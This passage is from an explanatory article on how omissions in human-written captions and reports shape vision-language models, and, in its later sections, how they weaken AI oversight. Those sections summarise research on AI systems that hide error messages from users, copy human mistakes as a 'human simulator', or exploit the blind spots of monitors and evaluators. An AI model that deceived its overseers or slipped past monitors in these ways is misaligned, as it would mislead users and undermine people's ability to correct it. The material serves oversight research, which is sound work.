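- **Negation:** 800 images of single objects. The model has to choose the one true caption of four, such as "a photo of a chair that is not metal".
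- **Time:** 200 questions about whether an image shows the moment before or after an event.

The table gives accuracy in percent. Pairs of expert annotators set the human estimate, which was 100 for every skill.

| Model | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| OpenCLIP, five sizes | 26.0–30.6 | 43.4–64.1 | 11.5–13.2 | 52.0–59.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37.6 | 47.3 | 33.4 | 72.5 |
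| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 98.3 | 85.8 | 56.1 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 98.5 | 84.6 | 46.4 | 81.5 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 90.9 | 22.2 | 95.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |

OpenCLIP did worse than guessing on negation because it ignored the word "not". For a picture of a red wooden chair, the caption "not metal" is right and "not red" is wrong. A model that ignores "not" matches the picture to "red" rather than "metal", so it picks the wrong caption. OpenCLIP's counting scores may be too high, because the counting images came from LAION and the models may have seen them in training.

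### More data and larger models

To test whether scale helps, Kamath and colleagues compared 32 OpenCLIP models. They varied in size, in the number of image-caption pairs (80 million, 400 million or 2 billion) and in the number of examples they saw during training (3, 13 or 34 billion). On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, errors fall steeply as models and datasets grow. The four skills followed different patterns:

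- Spatial reasoning and time did not improve.
- Negation improved very slightly, but the error rate stayed near 87 percent.
- Counting improved, but so slowly that reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computing.

Counting is also the skill with the most examples in LAION. If a larger collection comes from people with the same writing habits, it has more captions with "left of", but their share stays at about 0.1 percent.

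The paper's title overstates this evidence. The curves describe one family of models, and Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that such trends can break down at much larger scales. Their table also includes an exception, the larger LLaVA-1.5, which was 24 points better than the smaller one on spatial questions but not much better at anything else. Nearly 5 percent of LLaVA's training texts contain spatial relations, so model size may start to help once there are enough examples.

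Speakers of other languages might mention different things, so Kamath and colleagues tested an OpenCLIP model whose training data included captions translated into English. It scored lower than the English-only model on spatial questions (27.4 versus 30.6 percent), counting (23.3 versus 43.4) and time (51.5 versus 58.5), and higher on negation (15.5 versus 11.5), though still below chance. They conclude that speakers of all languages omit this information. But they inferred this from the model's scores and did not count what the translated captions contain, so the result shows only that adding these captions didn't help.

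### Asking for what people leave out

Captions might lack negation and time because these are hard to put into words, or because people don't normally bother to mention them. Kamath and colleagues tested this by paying participants to caption the same 100 COCO photographs under four sets of instructions. Three sets came from existing datasets, including PixMo, which was used to train Molmo. The LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions asked for counts and positions. The researchers wrote the fourth set, which asked for counts, positions, negation and time. The table shows how many of the 100 captions written under each set contained each kind of information.

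| Information in the caption | COCO instructions | LLaVA-1.5 instructions | PixMo instructions | All four requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Counts | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Time | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

The photographs were the same each time, so their content can't explain the differences. Asking people to describe what was absent or what came before raised the number of captions with negation from 2 to 52 and the number mentioning time from 2 to 44, which would not have happened if people had found these things too difficult to describe. This supports habit as the main cause, but difficulty may still play a part, since about half of the captions lacked these statements even when the instructions requested them.

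COCO had only 2 captions about time, partly because its instructions told annotators not to describe what might have happened in the past or future. However, captions about time were just as rare under the LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions.

Longer captions did not solve the problem, because people wrote more of what they already tended to include. When participants had to write at least 50 words under the COCO instructions, 10 of 50 captions contained spatial relations and 25 contained counts, roughly double the earlier rates, but none contained negation or time.

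The researchers could not afford to train a large model on captions written under their instructions, so they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B on about 26,000 examples, 39 percent of which involved counting, the same share as in their captions. Its counting accuracy rose from 49.8 to 54.4 percent, compared with 50.7 percent after training on the same number of ordinary LLaVA examples. The 3.7-point difference is about 19 of the 507 questions. The added examples came from an existing set of counting questions, so this tested the effect of more counting data, not the new instructions.

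The rest of the evidence linking captions to skills is correlational. Molmo's data mentions counts more often than LLaVA's and Molmo counts better, but the models also differ in design, and Molmo's training included coordinates that mark where objects are. Other researchers blame training objectives that are too easy to satisfy. *CountVideoBench* (2026) attributes counting failures to image-text training data that gives models almost no information about number. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines the models' internals to see whether counting fails when they recognize the objects, represent the quantity or put the number into words. These explanations can all be partly right.

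### Captions written by language models

Developers increasingly have language models write captions, which could avoid human habits if the instructions were good enough. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's training text, and its instructions asked for object counts and relative positions. Number words appeared in 12.4 percent of LLaVA's texts and 10.8 percent of COCO's, but after the manual check the shares were 6.0 and 10.4 percent. Kamath and colleagues found that many of the discarded statements were false, such as "left of" when the object was on the right. The instructions led GPT-4 to write more statements about counts and positions, but it was not good enough at counting and locating objects to make them reliable.

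Without such instructions, a language model is likely to omit what people omit, because it learned from their writing. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi found that language models partly correct for this bias. The models estimate the plausibility of common but unstated things better than raw text counts do. But they also overestimate the plausibility of very rare things, which amplifies the bias in their training text.

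### How newer models do

The commercial models in Kamath's table date from 2024. Even then, three models with wholly or partly undisclosed training data scored above 97 percent on spatial questions. Models from late 2026 do well on harder tests of the same kind. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on 55 benchmarks and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched people at spatial reasoning about flat images. In *FlowBench* (2026), the same model was 89.9 percent accurate at predicting how objects in real photographs would be arranged after a movement, compared with 93.0 percent when it could see the result. This task is related to Kamath's before-and-after questions but tests a different skill.

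Two other tests are much harder for models than for people. *Same Space or Not* (2026) shows four views of a scene and asks which one contradicts the others. *PhysCount* (Lu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) asks questions about scenes with mirrors and glass, where one cat may appear twice.

| Test | Skill | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasheed and colleagues | Spatial reasoning, flat images | 96.0% | 95.8% |
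| Rasheed and colleagues | Spatial reasoning, 3D and several views | 89.6% | 94.1% |
| Rasheed and colleagues | Counting | 82.7% | 94.0% |
| *Same Space or Not* | Finding the contradictory view | 39.7% (Astra Pro) | 83.3% |
| Lu and colleagues | Groups with every count right | 3.4% | 96.0% |

The best of the 40 models in PhysCount, Gemini 3.7 Flash, got every answer right in only 13.4 percent of groups.

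Results on negation are less encouraging. *HANCLIP* (2026) reports that many CLIP-type models still score close to chance on questions with negation, though targeted training helps. In *HoloCount* (2026), by Deng, Qiao and Wan, the best models counted ordinary objects correctly about 90 percent of the time. But when the object was absent, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "zero" only 55.2 percent of the time. Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model, did so 96.4 percent of the time, so larger models are not always better at recognizing absence.

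The strong spatial results show that these weaknesses can be overcome, but not how. The companies may have used more data, better chosen data or both. Some of the improvement also comes from having models reason step by step before answering, so more captions are not the only way to improve these skills. Deng and colleagues found that Qwen3.5 models gained 10.6 to 15.4 points when they reasoned this way, and Astra's spatial scores also rose with more reasoning.

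### How captions differ from medical reports

Caption writers and radiologists both leave out what they think a reader doesn't need. But caption writers usually have no particular reader in mind, while radiologists are answering a colleague's question. So radiologists routinely rule out findings and compare the image with earlier exams, which are two of the four things that captions lack.

An absence can be worth mentioning when a description has a specific purpose. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking MLLMs via Cognitive Expected Scene Graph for Safety-Critical Visual Negation Understanding* that it is correct but trivial to say a scene contains no basketball. They therefore collected captions about safety, where it matters that an angle grinder has no guard or that a worker has no face shield. Similarly, radiologists write that there is no pneumothorax much more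 often when the referring doctor has asked about one.

The caption "a cat and a dog" doesn't show which animal is on the left, but it doesn't teach a model anything false about their positions either. More captions therefore add correct examples, however rare, and OpenCLIP's counting did slowly improve. But when a radiology report omits a finding that is present and developers count it as absent, the model is trained on a wrong answer, and more reports of the same kind reinforce the error. The problem in radiology may therefore be worse than the poor returns from scale in captions suggest.

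## What this means for overseeing AI with human-written text

Developers outside medicine also train and check AI systems with text that people wrote for other reasons, such as code reviews, worked solutions and incident reports. If the writers left out some of what they saw, the systems developers use to catch an AI's mistakes may miss the same things. The medical studies don't measure how often this happens elsewhere, but developers can use them to decide where to look for it.

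### Who wrote the text, and for whom

Four oversight methods depend on this kind of text. The table gives a typical writer and reader for each. The last column is inferred from how people write for one another, not measured.

| Method | Writer | Intended reader | What would probably go unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating expert work, such as code | A programmer | Colleagues who maintain the program | Approaches that failed, risks the team already knows |
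| Rewarding agreement with a reference answer | The author of a solution | A student or examiner | Other correct answers, true points beyond the question |
| Training a monitor on past reviews or incident reports | A reviewer or safety officer | The author of the work, or a manager | Minor faults, problems settled in conversation, near misses |
| Explaining a model's internal features with human descriptions | People who captioned images or wrote about a subject | Anyone | Whatever is ordinary, absent or hard to name |

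The risk depends on the task as well as the method. If the reference answer to a mathematics problem is a single number, that number is all that's needed to compute the reward. But a reference report leaves out many true statements, and a reward for matching it can penalize a model for making them, as with the enlarged heart that the clinician didn't mention.

A monitor is software that flags suspicious work by another AI. If it learns from past reviews, it learns how likely a reviewer is to comment on a flaw. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers comment on 80 percent of the security flaws in a company's payment code but only 10 percent of those in its internal tools. A monitor that learns these habits perfectly scores equally obvious flaws 0.8 in the payment code and 0.1 in the internal tools. If it flags only code that scores above 0.5, it never flags the flaws in internal tools. If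 developers also penalize a coding agent in proportion to the monitor's score, the penalty for a flaw in an internal tool is an eighth as large as for one in the payment code, so training discourages flaws mainly where reviewers used to mention them.

Human descriptions can also limit what researchers notice inside a model. The search that linked "wiring" to abnormal chest X-rays could only find features that fit a word on its list. Captions rarely mention what is absent, so a vision-language model trained on them may be poor at recognizing that a feature responds to the absence of something, such as the guard on a machine.

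### Judgments that developers request

Developers who pay people to rate an AI's answers can ask about every case. A rater who has to choose between "correct" and "incorrect" can't skip the question, so omissions are less of a problem. But raters may trust the AI too much or look mainly for evidence that supports their first impression.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied how well people judge a model that is usually right. They recruited 192 people to answer difficult questions outside their expertise with help from GPT-4, which was right 75 percent of the time. Half first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong but not more accurate overall. In a second study, participants checked GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones.

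An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) had been more encouraging, because people working with a language model did better than either the model or people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed its data and found that, on factual questions, participants who talked with the model for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have done well overall by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. That strategy stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

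A rater who checks an AI's answer against an existing report may both trust the AI too much and miss whatever the report left out.

### The human simulator

Whether the labels come from old reports or paid raters, a model could learn to predict what people would say instead of what is true. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain this with a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. An AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a planned series of actions. Developers add another part, the reporter, to answer questions about what the predictor has inferred, such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence.

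Two very different reporters would do well in this training:

- A *direct translator* turns the predictor's information about the diamond into an answer.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

Suppose the predictor forecasts that a thief will take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. The direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe, because a person watching the video would think so.

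If people label every training case correctly, the two reporters give the same answers and receive the same training penalty. When people make a mistake, the human simulator copies it and receives a lower penalty than the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set human mistakes aside because the problem exists without them.

Clinicians' reports contain many such mistakes if an unmentioned finding counts as absent. Suppose 100 intensive care X-rays clearly show an enlarged heart, but only 30 of the reports mention it. A model that gives each heart a 99 percent probability of being enlarged gets an average penalty of 3.23. A model that predicts what the radiologist will write gives each one 30 percent and gets an average penalty of 0.61. Training on these labels therefore strongly favors predicting what the radiologist will write.

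The direct translator may not be simpler than the human simulator, so developers can't rely on simplicity to make training find it. An appendix to the 2021 report illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object people recognize, so it grows in proportion to the size of the objects, while a human simulator needs only the rules by which people expect objects to behave, which grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the simulator could be the simpler of the two.

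This argument shows that the training method can fail, not that it usually will. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works even in the worst case, though they found it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer harder ones honestly.

Telling a model that people are mistaken may not stop it from copying their mistakes. Language models choosing between lotteries make some of the same errors as people, such as giving too much weight to unlikely outcomes, even though the calculation is easy. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) suggests that models imitate such errors even when the text describes them as errors, so research papers on human bias could make models more biased. If that is right, a note in the training data that radiologists often leave enlarged hearts out of their reports might not stop a model from leaving them out too.

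### Evaluators who see only part of the situation

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback when people can't see everything the AI did. In this method, people compare an AI's attempts at a task, and training favors the kind they prefer. In the paper's example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages, so a user who sees none doesn't know whether the installation failed.

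Let $G(s)$ be the true value of a sequence of events $s$, and let $B(s \mid o)$ be the probability the user gives to $s$ after observing $o$. The user judges the attempt by its expected value,

$$\sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s),$$

and training raises this number instead of $G(s)$. Suppose a failed installation with a visible error has a value of −5, and one with a hidden error has a value of −6 because it is harder to repair. A user who sees no error thinks there is a 90 percent chance that nothing went wrong (value 0) and a 10 percent chance of a hidden error. The user's estimate is −0.6, so the assistant does much better by hiding the error, even though the result is worse. These numbers are invented, but the mistake is the same as in the medical data, where developers take a missing mention as a sign that nothing is wrong.

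Lang and colleagues prove that when what people see follows directly from what happened, and training produces behavior that looks best to them but isn't actually best, the AI will do at least one of two things. It may make its results look better than they are (deceptive inflation), or it may give up some real value to make a good impression (overjustification), for example by filling the output with unnecessary logs.

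Developers could correct for this if they knew what the user believes after each observation. Sometimes that is enough to recover the true values. In other cases, several sets of values fit every comparison the user could make, so collecting more comparisons wouldn't identify the true one. The mention probability causes the same difficulty, because reports alone can't show whether a finding is rare or just rarely mentioned.

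### When models outperform their labels

A model can sometimes be more accurate than the labels it learns from. If 30 percent of the labels for a yes-or-no question are wrong at random, a model that learns the most common label for each kind of case can still be right every time. A pretrained model may also already know the relevant concept and need the labels only to identify which one the developers mean. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) explains that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and that the intended behavior may be simpler to learn than that behavior plus all the mistakes in the feedback.

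The classic experiments are in Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. Their main measure was the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

$$\frac{\text{strong model with weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with true labels} - \text{weak model}}.$$

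For example, the image model AlexNet classified 56.6 percent of test images correctly. A stronger model reached 74.9 percent when trained on true labels and 64.2 percent when trained on AlexNet's labels, so with AlexNet's labels it recovered 41.5 percent of the gap between 56.6 and 74.9 percent.

Most of the experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family. On standard language tasks, the strong models recovered more than 20 percent of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest often recovered more than half. When the strong model and its supervisor differed most in size, adding a training term that let the strong model confidently disagree with its labels raised the recovery from about 25 to nearly 80 percent. Larger models also copied fewer of the supervisor's errors. EleutherAI, a research group, later tested open models and found that the strong ones consistently outperformed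 their supervisors on 21 language datasets.

The strong model did worse when it had to predict which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer, usually recovering only about 10 percent of the gap. This task is closer to real oversight than the language benchmarks are.

### Errors that a model can predict

The strong models also learned some of the supervisor's mistakes. When the gap between the two models was large, accuracy on the true labels often rose at first and then fell before the strong model had seen all the training data once. Burns and colleagues tested whether the type of error mattered by training simple classifiers on labels with different kinds of error:

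- With random errors, the classifier became much more accurate than its labels.
- With labels that were just as accurate but had errors it could reproduce exactly, it improved very little.
- With random errors added to reproducible ones, it removed the random errors and ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been without them.

Burns and colleagues also made the weak model's answers trivial to copy by adding them to the questions. The strong model then recovered 0.2 percent of the gap on average, compared with about 20 percent on the original tasks. They warn that their main results may be too optimistic, because future models that learn from human text will probably be very good at predicting what people say.

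If radiologists leave enlarged hearts out of their reports mainly for patients in intensive care, a model can partly predict the omissions from the image, so they are more like reproducible errors than random ones.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, describe the effect mathematically for linear models. They split the supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't. For the simplest type of student, the average squared error is

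$$A + \lVert e_{\parallel} \rVert^2,$$

where $A$ is the student's error with perfect labels and $e_{\parallel}$ is the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent. The student filters out the rest. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. An accuracy figure for the labels therefore doesn't show whether the student will do better or worse than its supervisors.

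Supervisors who agree can still share an error. Each supervisor's label is $f + e_j$, where $f$ is the truth and $e_j$ is that supervisor's error. Adding any $h$ to $f$ and subtracting it from every $e_j$ leaves all the labels unchanged. If every reviewer misses the same flaw, their reviews look just as they would if the flaw didn't exist. Li and Cai prove that even unlimited unlabeled data can't resolve this ambiguity, although a limited number of correct labels can. Their experiments used only synthetic data.

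More training on biased labels doesn't solve the problem either. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, within its framework, that training on biased weak labels does not converge on the truth. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) recommends against training the strong model for too long, since it may overfit to the supervisor's errors.

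*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that strong models often ended up worse than their weak supervisors when the data changed between training and use. Its method learns how much weight to give each of several supervisors, and it beat the alternatives by more than 30 percent on the changed data. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead uses a model's internal activations to estimate which of the weak supervisor's labels are correct.

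Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied supervisors that had learned from unbalanced data, such as photographs in which most water birds are on water. The student model outperformed its supervisor on all four image datasets when rare combinations were equally rare in both models' training data. The gain shrank as those proportions became less similar, even if the student's images were better balanced. Retraining the student on the cases it was most confident about improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. It also raised accuracy on the worst group by a relative 4 to 21 percent on the three datasets that had a clear worst group.

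Harris and colleagues tried telling the model how reliable its evaluator was. Their model judged a user's answers to simple sums, and the reward partly favored agreeing with the user. Each training prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed, and the test prompts described an evaluator who could not be swayed. The model accepted 21.6 percent of wrong answers, compared with 47.9 percent without the descriptions. But three of the nine training runs failed. In a second experiment, a model trained on politically slanted articles was even-handed in 64.8 percent of cases with the descriptions and 49.8 percent without them. Both figures were below the 82.0 percent it scored before this training.

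Developers could try something similar with clinicians' reports. They could label each training report with its ward and purpose, then ask the trained model to write a report for a reader who wants every finding. Harris and colleagues did not test their method on omissions, and it requires someone to know how the writers' habits differ.

### What carries over from medicine

The medical evidence shows how writers' omissions pass into models and tests, in a field where experts can check the image. The mention-probability formula applies to any text whose writers choose what to include, so a monitor trained on code reviews could likewise inherit the reviewers' omissions.

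Bad labels may degrade even capable models. The models that Kobayashi and colleagues trained could already detect many findings, but they still lost sensitivity when they imitated clinicians' reports.

The size of the effect in clinicians' reports doesn't predict its size in other text. For example, knowing how often radiologists leave out enlarged hearts doesn't help estimate how many security flaws code reviewers leave out. Developers of general AI systems also combine several sources of feedback, including automatic tests and judgments they ask people to make, which may correct some omissions. Measuring the effect in those systems would require cases where someone knows the truth independently of the text.

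### Checks that developers can make

Developers can estimate the mention probability by asking experts to examine a random sample of cases without the original text, then counting how many of the problems they find are also in that text. They should do this separately for each setting in which the writers' habits may differ. Random samples can miss rare problems. If a problem occurs in 1 percent of cases, a sample of 100 has a 37 percent chance of containing none, and it takes about 300 cases to lower that chance to 5 percent.

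This check covers only problems that experts can see. Suppose experts find half of all flaws, and reviewers mention 80 percent of those and none of the rest. The reviewers' true mention rate is then 40 percent. Developers can plant flaws to measure what both groups miss, but people can only plant flaws they understand.

**Review forms can ask for explicit absences.** A form can list the main risks and have the reviewer mark whether they found each one, looked and found nothing, or didn't check. In the captioning experiment, people mentioned absences far more often when instructed to. The answers are still limited by what the reviewer can see. If an AI has removed the errors from a log, a reviewer who reads it will honestly report that there were none. Reviewers may also start to tick "found nothing" out of habit, much as clinicians use template sentences in medical notes.

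**Audits should compare subgroups.** Medical reports can be grouped by ward or by the referring doctor's question, and code reviews by the type of program, the reviewer's experience or the urgency of the change. If reviewers mention flaws much more often in one group than in another, that is a reason to check those cases directly, because either the flaws or the reviewers' habits may differ. If no expert can determine the truth, an audit can reveal disagreement between groups but not an error they all share.

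**It helps to keep a test whose labels don't come from the original text.** They could come from later outcomes, from experts who haven't read the text or, for software, from running the program. The most informative cases are those in which the original writers were wrong or silent and someone with better information knows the answer. A model that gets these cases right isn't just copying the writers, but it could still be predicting what the better-informed experts would say, and then it would fail where they do.

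Success on cases that people can check may not extend to harder ones. When Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles, the models improved on average but not on the hardest puzzles, where they sometimes did slightly worse than without the training. On language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well on harder ones, so whether success extends to harder cases depends on the task. More sensors or more careful evaluators would let people check more cases, but Christiano and colleagues warn that a sufficiently sophisticated AI might find plans that fool every sensor and evaluator.
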